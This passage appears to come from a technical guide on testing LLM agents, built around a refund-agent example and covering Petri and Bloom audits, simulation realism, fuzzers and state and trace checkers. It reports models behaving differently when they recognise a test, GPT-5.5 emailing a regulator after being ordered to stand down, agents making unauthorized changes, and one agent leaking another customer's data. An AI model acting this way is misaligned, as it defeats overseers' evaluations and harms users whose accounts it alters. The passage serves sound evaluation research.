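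This freedom helps the auditor find failures but makes it hard to measure how often they occur. If an auditor tries eight approaches with the refund agent and only the eighth makes it fail, the tester learns that the agent can fail. "One in eight" would mean little as a failure rate, because the auditor chose each approach after seeing that the previous ones hadn't worked. Bloom leaves out rollback for this reason and runs many scenarios once each. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and then Bloom to measure how common it is.

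The two tools have since partly merged. In the version described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, Bloom writes the instructions and a scoring guide, then Petri's auditor runs the scenarios and its judge scores the results. The tester can edit the generated scenarios before running them.

### When the tested model notices

A model that recognizes that it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. The refund agent might follow the policy strictly because the customer sounds like an examiner, and the shop would get a falsely reassuring result.

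Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tried to remove signs that could reveal to a model that it is being tested. Some are flaws in the simulation, such as implausible users, inconsistent tool replies or obviously planted temptations. Others are part of the test, since a scenario that tests whether a model misuses secret information has to give it some. The January release added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves before the tested model sees it, and triggers a rewrite if the move seems unrealistic. Anthropic also rewrote the instructions by hand, adding specific names and places, deleting statements that the model was not being watched, and moving opportunities for misbehaviour to later in the conversation.

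On Claude models, the median relative reduction in awareness of being tested was 21.7% with the rewritten instructions alone, 37.2% with the classifier alone, and 47.3% with both. These figures cover only models that mention the test in their reasoning. The changes also led some models to miss the better-hidden opportunities to misbehave. A drop in misbehaviour after such a change may therefore mean only that fewer models found the opportunity.

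Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026, when Anthropic handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. This version separates the auditor from the tested model, so testers can change either one alone. An add-on called Dish runs the tested model inside the software people actually use it with. According to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*, that software supplies the system prompt and tools, which the auditor would otherwise have to invent.

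*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) added a method called critique refinement. Before each move, the auditor drafts several versions, a copy of the tested model criticizes them, and another copy picks the one that looks most like real use. To measure the effect, the researchers showed the tested model one audit and one real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the audit about half the time.

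| Tested model | Audits that won, ordinary Petri | Audits that won, critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Even the improved audits were usually easy to recognize. But the models may not have suspected anything during the test, because an audit is easier to recognize next to a real conversation. Their actual awareness probably falls between what they say unprompted and what they can detect when asked.

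More realism also changed which failures appeared. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It did so after it had found documented wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down, and had no human to turn to. The realistic audits never combined these conditions, and in them GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, refused when the harm was stated openly in an ordinary audit, but more often went along when the harm was part of routine work in a realistic one. An unrealistic test can therefore overstate or understate how often a model misbehaves.

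Refinement takes a lot of extra computing. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount on longer audits with rollback, they found more serious misbehaviour, but in less realistic conversations. Scenarios can also start from real interactions. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) introduces *continuation audits*, which begin with public records of ordinary coding sessions. A shop could do much the same with past refund chats, after removing the customers' personal details.

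### Simulated tools lose track of the state

A simulated tool has to produce a believable reply and also keep track of what each call has changed. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested these abilities separately in *EnvSimBench*, using 400 tool calls from 167 of the coded environments generated by Song and colleagues' EnvScaler. For each call, a language model received the environment's complete state and the tool's code, and had to predict the reply and every change to the state. The correct answers came from running the code.

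All seven models predicted the resulting state correctly at least 99% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 72% for calls that made one change, and no model exceeded 4% for calls that made five. The models often gave the right reply even when they predicted the wrong state. For state-changing calls, GLM-5 got 82% of the replies right but only 21% of the new states.

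In the refund shop, a simulated payment tool with this fault might confirm a refund but leave the order marked as unrefunded. If the agent then issues the refund again, the checker counts the simulation's mistake as the agent's. Other errors in the benchmark came from invented rules. Three models rejected some wildlife sightings over supposedly invalid latitudes such as 38.75, though these are ordinary latitudes and the tool's code didn't restrict them.

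The scoring was strict. A prediction counted as wrong if a single field differed, and about a quarter of the failures on calls with three or more changes involved values such as timestamps, which nobody could predict exactly without running the code. In another respect the test was easier than real simulation, because the models received the correct state with every call. An auditor in Petri usually has to keep track of the state of its invented shop through a whole conversation, and EnvSimBench doesn't measure how errors build up over many calls. Petri's invented shop also doesn't have to match a real program, so mistakes in it matter when they contradict something the agent has already seen or a rule that the checker relies on.

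### Simulated customers are too easy

A language model usually plays the customer, even when ordinary code runs the tools. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested one agent on 165 tasks from τ-bench, first with 451 people playing the customers and then with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users.

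The people were less helpful than the simulated customers. About 29% of their messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once, and when something went wrong they politely changed course, where a person might complain that "this is ridiculous". More capable models weren't reliably more lifelike. Telling one model to behave more like the people in the study improved some features but made the overall match worse. The people were also playing roles, so real customers, with their own money at stake, may differ even more from the simulated ones.

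The size of the error also depends on who the real customers are. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rate with a simulated customer averaged 50%. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with American participants who spoke Standard American English. With speakers of African American Vernacular English it succeeded 39.4% of the time, so the simulation overestimated the agent's success rate with them by about 11 points.

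Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderate ones. The underestimate may be partly due to luck. The "hardest" tasks were those that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, but an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail it five times in a row about a third of the time. Luck explains the overestimate less well. Tasks with 60% success in simulation dropped to 39% with people, whereas luck alone would tend to move them toward the average for all the retail tasks, which was nearer 68%.

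A simulated user can also spoil a test by ignoring its instructions. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and varied only the model that played the user. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. A judge found that the simulated user had broken its instructions in 24.4% of the successful runs, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. One simulated user opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way" and a phone number. Another said it was switching off airplane mode but never did.

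Talking too early hardly affected the success rate, so a tester who looks only at the score wouldn't notice it. But it removes part of the task. If the refund customer opens with her name, address and order number, the tester learns little about whether the agent would have asked for them. The tester can check the customer's side of each trace as well as the agent's, and set aside runs in which the customer didn't follow the script.

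### What an acted scenario gives up

*Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* shows how much a scenario can change between repeats. The study tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro would secretly sabotage code in 16 scenarios, each run five times with ordinary Petri and five times with a "blueprint" that specified the system prompt, the tools, the files and the auditor's role in advance. With ordinary Petri, the auditor invented a new environment for every repeat, and the task, the amount of pressure and the opportunity for sabotage all varied. The blueprint kept the file structure identical and the contents similar.

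The blueprints made repeated runs easier to compare but did not specify a correct end state. No particular line of code or tool call was defined in advance as sabotage, so language models and then people checked the traces. They found no clear sabotage in 160 runs, and a high rate of false alarms slowed the work.

Ordinary code can still check some of the refund agent's rules, because the trace contains the agent's real tool calls even if a language model invented all the replies. For example, it can check that the agent called the identity tool before the payment tool and didn't pay the same order twice during the conversation. Checks that depend on the shop's records are less reliable. If the simulated lookup gives the price as $60 the first time and $80 the second, there is no true price for judging whether an $80 refund was too much.

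Scenarios acted out by language models are harder to repeat exactly. A tester can save the written scenario and run it again, but the simulated customer and tools may respond differently. The tester can save their replies too, but these stop fitting once the agent does something new. Meridian Labs has added an error message to Petri for replays that depart from the recording. Bloom can send identical messages every time, but only in tests with a single question and answer. For longer conversations, the tester has to run the scenario several times and measure how often the agent fails. When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, scores were steady for scenarios that almost always or almost never brought out the behaviour being tested, but varied widely for those in between.

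Environments that a language model writes but ordinary code runs, like those of EnvScaler and Agent World Model, avoid much of this loss. In *ClawEnvKit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 1,040 such environments for $80, each of which logs every tool call. Because the scoring uses the log, an agent gets no credit for actions it only claims to have taken. A judge may decide up to 55% of the score, and ordinary code decides the rest.

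One sensible way to test the refund agent is to have a language model invent the situations and play the customer, while code keeps track of the orders and payments. The widow's story needs no new programming in this setup, but the voucher from another shop does, because the database has no field for it. Having a language model act out the voucher scenario a few dozen times is an easy way to find out whether vouchers confuse the agent and are therefore worth adding to the coded shop.

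## Using feedback to steer the search toward failures

Suppose the refund agent fails in one out of 10,000 generated scenarios, and each conversation costs 20 cents. If the generator draws every scenario independently, the tester spends about $2,000 for each failure. The tenth failure costs as much to find as the first, because the results of one run don't affect which scenario is chosen next.

Chip engineers have measured how wasteful random testing can be. *Hybrid Intelligent Testing in Simulation-Based Verification* (Masamba, Eder and Blackmore, 2022) describes a radar processor whose tests should reach about 6,000 situations. Reaching them all takes roughly two million random tests, at about two hours each, but only some 3,000 well-chosen ones.

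### The feedback loop

A fuzzer reduces the waste by building new scenarios out of earlier ones that turned out to be interesting. In outline:

```text
pool      = a few starting scenarios, each with weight 1
mutations = ways to change a scenario, each with weight 1
seen      = empty set
failures  = empty list

repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent   = pick from pool, in proportion to weight
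    mutation = pick from mutations, in proportion to weight
    child    = mutation(parent)
    if child breaks a constraint: start again

    trace = run(agent, child)
    if checker(trace) finds a failure:
        add child and trace to failures

    new = signals(trace) minus seen
    if new is not empty:
        add child to pool, and new to seen
        raise the weights of parent and mutation
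    otherwise:
        lower the weights of parent and mutation
```

The function `signals` picks out whatever the tester counts as new behaviour. For the refund agent, this could be the order of the tool calls. Only the first run that goes "look up, verify, pay" adds its scenario to the pool. The first run that goes "look up, pay, verify" also adds its scenario, even if the checker has no rule about that order.

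The loop can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to find a failure that depends on several conditions at once. With independent draws, the failure that needs a customer with two cards, an earlier refund and a new address takes an average of 1,000 runs to find if each feature has a one in ten chance. Suppose instead that each mutation redraws one of these features, and that every added feature changes the agent's behaviour in a way that `signals` detects. If the loop always builds on the best scenario so far, it needs about 10 runs to get the first feature, 15 more for the second and 30 more for the third. The total of 55 runs costs $11, compared with $200 for independent draws.

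This is close to the best case. If the agent behaves the same with two of the features as with none, the loop doesn't keep the intermediate scenarios and loses its advantage. A language-model agent may also behave differently when the scenario hasn't changed, so the loop can reward a mutation for a chance result. Running a promising scenario twice before adding it to the pool would help, but this takes another conversation.

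Savings in practice can be much smaller. Masamba and colleagues simulated test selection using a database of about 86,000 stored results. Random selection needed 44,200 tests to reach 99% of the listed situations. Predicting which tests would fill the remaining gaps saved 6% of them, choosing the tests least like earlier ones saved 16%, and the best combination saved 18%. That combination still needed about 36,000 tests, twelve times as many as the well-chosen set. One likely reason variety did better than prediction is that a predictor has few examples to learn from when a situation has hardly ever occurred.

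### Learning from weaker agents

Rare failures cause the same shortage of examples. If the checker reports only pass or fail, and every run so far has passed, there is no way to tell from its verdicts which scenarios came closest to failing.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in a simulated humanoid trained to stay on its feet. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, a tester who drew starting positions at random would need more episodes than the agent was trained on.

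The researchers used records from training, when earlier versions of the agent fell far more often, to train a neural network to predict how likely a fall was from a given starting position. To test the final agent, they drew many starting positions from the usual distribution, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. Running the network takes almost no time compared with running an episode, so the tester can reject most positions without trying them.

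In the median case, the humanoid fell after 33 episodes instead of 110,000. Finding a failure took about 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours. For agents that drove a simulated car around randomly generated tracks, the median dropped from 1,000 episodes to 5. A simpler method, replaying the starting positions that had caused falls in training, often helped. But it found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents, because that agent had learned to handle all those positions and still fell from others.

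The predictor works only if the final agent fails in much the same way as its predecessors. A shop could train one on the failures of last year's refund agent, or of a cheaper model with the same instructions. This predictor would probably help find mistakes that the new agent shares but makes less often, such as miscounting the refund period, but do little to find mistakes that only the new agent makes.

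### Searching for the most likely failure

A steered search can also succeed too easily. In a driving simulator, another car can always swerve into the agent's lane at the last moment, and no driver could avoid the crash. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the most probable route to a failure. Their method treats everything in the environment that varies by chance, such as wind or the movements of other vehicles, as a series of disturbances $x_0, \dots, x_T$. It needs a model of how likely each disturbance is in the current state $s_t$, and searches for the series that maximizes

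$$\prod_{t=0}^{T} p(x_t \mid s_t)$$

among those that end in failure. A sudden swerve has a low probability, so a crash that follows from ordinary driving ranks higher.

A second agent, trained with reinforcement learning, chooses the disturbances and is rewarded for causing failures through likely ones. One version does this by choosing random seeds, so it needs access to the simulator's random number generator but not its internal state.

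Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, and reported the near-collisions they found to its developers. They also searched for encounters in which the new system failed and the older one didn't. Before an update, a shop could similarly run the old and new refund agents on each scenario and steer the search towards cases that only the new one gets wrong.

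*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures than the earlier tree search, with less effort. But Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the method still tends to find unavoidable failures and to repeat the same types. They found a wider range of failures after adding knowledge about driving to the search's reward. For the refund agent, an unavoidable failure might involve an impostor who knows every detail needed to pass the identity check. The shop may want to know about this failure, but only once, and the remedy is a better identity check.

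### MDPFuzz and its replication

In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) applied the pool-and-mutate loop to agents that drive cars, avoid aircraft collisions and play games. They argue that a predictor trained on past crashes depends heavily on its training data and limits the discovery of new kinds of crash. MDPFuzz needs no such data. It mutates only the starting state, and keeps a mutated state if the agent earns less reward than it did from the original, or if the run passes through an unfamiliar sequence of states. A statistical model fitted to earlier runs estimates how unfamiliar a sequence is. In 12-hour runs on five agents, MDPFuzz found 598 crashes in total.

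Agents that control vehicles or play games usually have a running score, and a drop in that score can be a sign of trouble long before a crash. MDPFuzz also measures how unfamiliar a sequence is. This is the more elaborate part of the method, and Pang and colleagues reported that it led the search to more crashes.

In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion. They rewrote MDPFuzz from its published description and ran it on seven tasks, with 5,000 tests each. A version that kept only the scenarios with lower reward found at least as many failures as the full version on every task. It found 175% more on an aircraft-collision task and 33% more in a driving simulator. On every task except driving, the full version spent more time measuring unfamiliarity than running tests.

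The original code also had bugs. In one task, the pool held the final states of earlier runs instead of their starting states, so the fuzzer mutated situations in which the agent had already crashed or finished. Mazouni and colleagues reproduced the original advantage on that task with the bugs in place, but it disappeared once they fixed the bugs.

Steering itself usually helped, as both versions of the fuzzer found more failures than random testing on six of the seven tasks. The exception was a moon-landing task, where all three methods did equally well. An advantage would have been most useful there, because failures were hardest to find, arising from only about 0.5% of starting states.

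### FLARE

A refund conversation has no intermediate score to guide the search, because the payment is either right or wrong and the conversation can look ordinary until the agent makes it. Recent fuzzers for language-model agents therefore use new behaviour as their signal, although that is the part of MDPFuzz that did not hold up.

*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tests systems in which several language-model agents share a task. In one system that makes short videos, a script writer supplies the text, a voice actor and a graphic designer work from it, and a director is supposed to assemble the video and then end the job. But a setting forbids any agent from speaking twice in a row, so the director can't end the job after assembling the video, and the system gets stuck in a loop. FLARE looks for such failures in four steps.

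1. **Specification.** A language model reads the source code and writes down what each agent should do, which tools it should call, the order in which the agents depend on each other, and when the system should stop.
2. **Space of behaviours.** A model lists the tasks that each agent can carry out and the valid orders in which the agents can act. *Intra-agent coverage* is the share of the first list that the runs have exercised, and *inter-agent coverage* is the share of the second.
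3. **Fuzzing.** A model writes a set of starting tasks. Mutations then swap the language model behind one of the agents, change its temperature, or change the order of the agents where the system leaves this open. If either kind of coverage rises, the starting point and the mutation become more likely choices.
4. **Review.** One model compares the log of each run with the specification, and a second model checks its findings.

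FLARE keeps the user's request the same during mutation, because a different request would need a different specification. Its mutations therefore change the agents more than the scenario. If a system fails only after FLARE swaps one agent's model, the failure occurred in a modified system that the developers may never use.

Hui and colleagues ran FLARE on 16 open-source applications of 80 to 550 lines of code each and compared it with three existing fuzzers. LLM-Fuzzer was designed to get harmful text out of a single model, while Frelatage and PythonFuzz test ordinary Python programs.

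| | FLARE | LLM-Fuzzer | Frelatage | PythonFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-agent coverage | 96.9% | 84.4% | 87.4% | 71.9% |
| Intra-agent coverage | 91.1% | 90.1% | 82.1% | 79.1% |
| Crashes found | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Other failures found | 56 | could not detect | could not detect | could not detect |

The paper reports 56 failures specific to multi-agent systems in its abstract, but 61 such failures and 5 crashes in its introduction. The detailed results show that the 61 already includes the crashes, so the introduction counts them twice.

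It is tempting to credit the 56 failures to better coverage, but the comparison can't show that. The other fuzzers could report only crashes. If one of them had made an agent analyse property listings in Milan when its instructions said Rome, as happened in a FLARE run, nothing would have flagged the mistake. On crashes, which all four tools could detect, FLARE found one fewer than LLM-Fuzzer. (The extra crash came from an attack that overfilled the model's context, which FLARE doesn't attempt.)

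The differences in coverage are also less impressive than they look. The best two tools have almost equal intra-agent coverage. FLARE leads Frelatage by 9.5 points in inter-agent coverage, but about six of those points come from a single chess program on which FLARE scored 100% and the other tools scored zero.

Another experiment suggests that the checker is important to FLARE's results. When Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro as the model that runs FLARE, inter-agent coverage fell to 90.6%, but the number of failures other than crashes rose from 56 to 67. They attribute the rise to Gemini better understanding how logs differ from specifications. Gemini also wrote the specifications and the lists of behaviours, so the two coverage figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the most likely explanation is that FLARE found more failures mainly because it could recognize more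 of them. A simple test would be to pass the other fuzzers' logs to the same two reviewing models.

### U-Fuzz

Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer comparison in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*. Their September 2026 tool, U-Fuzz, tests agents that store facts from earlier conversations. Such an agent can store the right fact and still use the wrong one. For example, if a customer seeking a refund moves house, the agent may store the new address but keep retrieving the old one.

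Each scenario in U-Fuzz consists of a stored memory and a question, and each mutation changes one of the two:

| Mutation | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Reword the question | The answer stays the same |
| Ask about something else in memory | The answer changes to match |
| Ask about something that isn't in memory | The agent gives no factual answer |
| Update the relevant fact | The agent uses the new value |
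| Delete the relevant fact | The agent no longer uses it |
| Change an unrelated fact | The answer stays the same |

The program works out the expected result from the records before it runs the agent, and rejects a mutation if it can't confirm that the change is valid. It keeps a scenario if the agent retrieved a stored fact that no run in the current round had reached, or retrieved known facts in a new combination or order. The choice doesn't depend on whether the run failed, so a checker's false alarms can't draw the search towards them.

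The researchers tested four memory systems with 8,000 runs per method on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations. This table shows the average number of distinct failures over three repetitions and, in brackets, the share of stored facts reached.

| Memory system | Random mutation | Rewarding new facts only | U-Fuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 12.7 (40%) | 27.7 (59%) | 45.3 (62%) |
| A-Mem | 21.7 (24%) | 31.3 (54%) | 73.3 (55%) |
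| Graphiti | 18.7 (27%) | 30.3 (47%) | 62.0 (46%) |
| MemOS | 15.0 (34%) | 30.0 (65%) | 53.7 (67%) |

U-Fuzz found more than three times as many failures as random mutation. It found 1.6 to 2.3 times as many as the method that rewarded only new facts, while reaching about the same share of memory, so the extra failures must have come mostly from trying different things with facts the search had already reached. Asking a language model to guess which scenarios would fail turned up fewer failures on all four systems, between 23 and 36.

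U-Fuzz gets its feedback from the list of facts the agent retrieved, which a tester can't always see. In another experiment, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers hid that list and kept scenarios whose answers were unlike any earlier answer. U-Fuzz still found more failures than random mutation, but the tester could no longer distinguish an agent that retrieved the wrong fact from one that misused the right one.

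### Testing the boundaries of a workflow

Some failures are possible only after several turns of conversation. The refund agent can't skip confirming a payment until the customer has identified herself and chosen an order. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) present AgentEval, a tool that talks to the agent to find the points where such failures become possible. It has no access to the agent's code or instructions.

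AgentEval starts with 12 exploratory conversations, or 16 for a more complex agent. After four warm-up conversations, a language model reads the conversations so far and picks a behaviour to explore further. A model then labels each of the agent's replies with an activity, such as "request confirmation". The program draws a graph with one node for each activity and an arrow wherever one activity directly followed another. For each node, a model then writes tests that lead the conversation to that activity and then do something awkward, such as changing an answer or skipping a step.

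The researchers tried this on four customer-service agents from τ³-bench, the successor to τ²-bench, with up to 50 boundary tests per agent and five repetitions. To see whether the graph helped, they compared it with simpler ways of choosing tests. People checked the reported faults.

| How AgentEval chose the tests | Distinct boundaries per agent | Confirmed faults in total |
|---|---|---|
| From the conversations alone | 36.2–39.0 | 32 |
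| At random turns in the conversations | 28.0–36.2 | 39 |
| With a summary of the graph | 35.6–41.0 | 21 |
| At each node of the graph | 38.8–46.0 | 43 |

The graph clearly helped spread the tests over more boundaries, but it is much less clear that it helped find faults. Choosing turns at random reached the fewest boundaries and still exposed 39 faults, only four fewer than the full method, and the numbers varied a lot between repetitions. A second language model, which could see the agents' code and tool calls, accepted 81 faults from the full method, but people judged only 43 of them to be real.

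Some of those faults were serious. In one test, a customer asked the retail agent to cancel a $360.55 order and then withdrew the request when the agent asked for confirmation, but the agent had already cancelled the order. In another, a customer insisted that somebody else's order was hers. The agent refused to help, but revealed the owner's user ID, city and ZIP code.

### Why the failures don't give a rate

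Like Petri's auditor, a steered search picks scenarios in response to earlier runs, so the share of runs that fail doesn't show how common failure is in real use. A growing pool distorts that share further. Once the pool contains the customer with two cards, an earlier refund and a new address, small changes to her name or her order often leave all three features in place. The agent may then fail dozens of times for the same reason, even if only one real customer in 1,000 has those features.

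Counting distinct failures, as Meng and colleagues did, removes most of the repetition but doesn't show how often each failure would occur in use. Uesato and colleagues could recover the true rate by giving less weight to the scenarios their search oversampled, because they knew how much it oversampled each one. In a loop with a growing pool and changing weights, the tester usually doesn't know how much each scenario is oversampled.

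A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. The agent may be reliable, or the signal may have led the search away from the failures, as the moon-landing result suggests can happen. Spending part of the budget on independent draws from a fixed distribution is a sensible precaution. These draws find fewer failures, but they provide an estimate of the failure rate for that distribution and show whether steering finds more failures than random sampling.

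## Checkers that read the final state and the record of actions

Ordinary code can often judge a run, however the tester chose the scenario. Such a checker takes almost no compute and always gives the same verdict on the same run, but the hard part is deciding what it should check.

Tests of ordinary software show which kinds of check are common. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* classified 500 tests that the coding agent Agentic-PBT wrote for ten programs, including databases, compilers and machine-learning libraries. The table below gives the share of tests that used each kind as their main check, and the right-hand column gives an equivalent check for the refund agent.

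| Kind of check | Share of tests | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Contract: one result meets a stated condition | 54% | The refund is no larger than the payment |
| Metamorphic: two related runs compare as they should | 21.3% | Polite and rude customers get the same refund |
| Differential: two implementations agree | 19.3% | The old and new agents pay the same amount |
| Round trip: an operation and its inverse cancel out | 3.5% | Reversing a refund restores the order |
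| Crash: the program keeps running | 1.5% | The conversation ends without an error |

The crash check was enough to find faults in many UNIX utilities, but it is now rare. It would also have missed most of the bugs these tests found. Of the 180 bugs the researchers reported to developers, 156 were wrong results and only 24 were crashes, hangs or uncaught exceptions.

A contract can still be too weak. A sorting function that loses half its input passes a test that checks only whether the output is in order. Similarly, an agent that never issues refunds passes a check that every refund is below the payment.

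### Comparing the state before and after

A *final-state checker* is a function $C(s_0, s_1)$ that takes the state of the environment before the run, $s_0$, and after it, $s_1$, and returns pass or fail. For the refund agent, the state is the shop's database. The scenario generator already computes whether the rules allow the refund, so it can also supply the correct amount, `due`, which is the requested amount if they do and zero if they don't. A minimal checker needs three lines:

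```python
def refund_correct(before, after, order_id, due):
    old = before["orders"][order_id]["refunded"]
    new = after["orders"][order_id]["refunded"]
    return new == old + due
```

Suppose Ana asks for a refund of the $60 she paid for an order, and the rules allow it. The run passes if the order's `refunded` field goes from 0 to 6,000 cents. It fails if the agent refunds only $30, refunds a different order, or tells Ana that the money is on its way without issuing the refund.

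Requiring an exact amount can be too strict, though. If Ana requests one cent more than she paid, the rules forbid the refund, so `due` is zero. But a sensible agent might offer her what she paid, and if she accepted, the checker would wrongly report a failure. The tester can accept several amounts or, like Yao and colleagues, tighten the simulated customer's instructions, here by telling it to insist on the extra cent.

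### Changes that nobody requested

The minimal checker reads one field of one order. If the agent refunds Ana's $60 and then also refunds her previous order, the run passes. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, describes the gap with two terms from program specification. The *postcondition* is the change that the task requires, and the *frame condition* is that everything else stays as it was. To check both, the code can build the whole expected state and compare it with the actual one:

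```python
from copy import deepcopy

def only_refund_changed(before, after, order_id, due):
    expected = deepcopy(before)
    expected["orders"][order_id]["refunded"] += due
    return after == expected
```

In a real database this comparison would nearly always fail, because every update also changes a timestamp somewhere. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) runs agents on copies of services such as Slack and Google Calendar, and computes which database rows the run added, deleted or modified. To avoid the timestamp problem, each task lists fields to ignore. It also lists the expected changes and how many of each there should be, and any other change fails the run.

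A checker can miss a repeated action if it doesn't count changes. AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps, tests for collateral damage. One task is to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The tests check which tables changed and whether the agent left existing requests alone, then match each new request to an expected share by its recipient. Abrich repeated the last of the three requests in the correct run. One coworker then had two requests for the same dinner, but the tests still passed because matching by recipient merged the duplicate with the original.

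Abrich tried such a repetition in 48 tasks built from 16 templates. The repetition made extra changes in five templates, and the tests caught these in three but missed them in two. The tests rejected all 168 runs in which Abrich had left out requested work or entered a wrong value. With one added line per faulty template, requiring an exact number of new records, the tests caught every duplicate and still accepted the correct runs. Abrich designed the edits after reading the test code, so these figures don't estimate how often AppWorld's tests are wrong.

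The added line is also a narrow fix. Abrich applied the repaired tests to 13 earlier agent runs that had passed the original ones. In one run that passed both versions, the agent had added the requested songs to a queue and then started playing music, which nobody had asked for.

The evidence must also survive until the checker reads it. In WorkArena, where agents fill in forms in a web browser, a script in the page sets a flag if the agent changes a field outside the task. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When Abrich called the checker once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which the agent had filled an extra field.

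*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents make changes that the user has not authorized. It tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the authorized changes, and the checker compares this list with the changes recorded in the trace. Of the runs that reached the goal, 12.8% also included an unauthorized change. Deliberately ambiguous requests, such as forwarding Alice's email when she has sent two with the same subject, inflate this figure. These tasks have no goal to reach, so every run counts as successful, and any change counts as a violation. On the other 156 tasks, the figure was 4.1%.

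Success rates are a poor guide to how often agents make unauthorized changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both reached the goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5% of its runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

Reading changes from the trace catches those that the agent made and then reversed, which comparing databases would miss. For example, paying the wrong customer is a failure even if the agent gets the money back a minute later. However, the benchmark defines the changes as a set, so two identical changes count as one. A checker built on this definition would need a separate count to catch a double refund.

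### The right result by a forbidden route

Take two runs in which Ana gets her $60:

| Call | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Look up the order | Look up the order |
| 1 | Verify identity | Pay $60 |
| 2 | Pay $60 | Verify identity |

Both runs leave the shop's orders in the same state, so a final-state checker gives them the same verdict. In trace B, though, the agent paid someone before checking their identity, and that person was Ana only by luck.

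Testers often want a checker to ignore the route an agent takes to the final state, since for many tasks any route is as good as another. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated office services, scores the database partly because doing so ignores the route. When a task has a mandatory procedure, however, an agent can reach the correct final state but break a binding rule on the way. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this *corrupt success*. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), *Beyond Task Completion* found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the successes that τ-bench reported.

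However, some violations matter much more than others. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of the 58 traces in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score on τ²-bench contained at least one procedural violation. But across all the Claude traces, 449 of the 723 violations consisted of writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. A shop that counted all violations equally could easily miss a few unverified refunds among hundreds of such messages.

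### Rules about order

*Temporal logic* is a notation for rules about the order of events. A formula is true or false at a given call in the trace, and the whole trace satisfies the formula if it is true at the first call. Three operators cover most of what a refund policy needs:

- $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$ ("always"): $\varphi$ is true at this call and every later one.
- $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$ ("eventually"): $\varphi$ is true at this call or at some later one.
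- $\neg\varphi\;\mathsf{W}\;\psi$ ("no $\varphi$ before $\psi$"): $\varphi$ stays false until a call at which $\psi$ is true. If that call never comes, $\varphi$ must stay false to the end.

The shop's rule that identity comes before payment becomes

$$\neg\,\text{pay}\;\;\mathsf{W}\;\;\text{verify}.$$

On trace A, call 0 is a lookup, so "pay" is false, as the formula requires. Call 1 is the verification, which lifts the restriction, so the payment at call 2 is allowed and the trace satisfies the rule. On trace B, "pay" is again false at call 0, but it is true at call 1, before any verification. The trace breaks the rule at that point, and the verification at call 2 doesn't change that.

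A single "always" or "eventually" can't distinguish the two traces. "Eventually pay" is true of both, and so is "always, if the agent pays, the amount is at most $60". Nesting one "eventually" inside another can distinguish them. The formula $\mathsf{F}(\text{verify} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{pay})$ requires a verification and then a payment, so it is true only of trace A. But it would also be false for an agent that rightly refused to pay.

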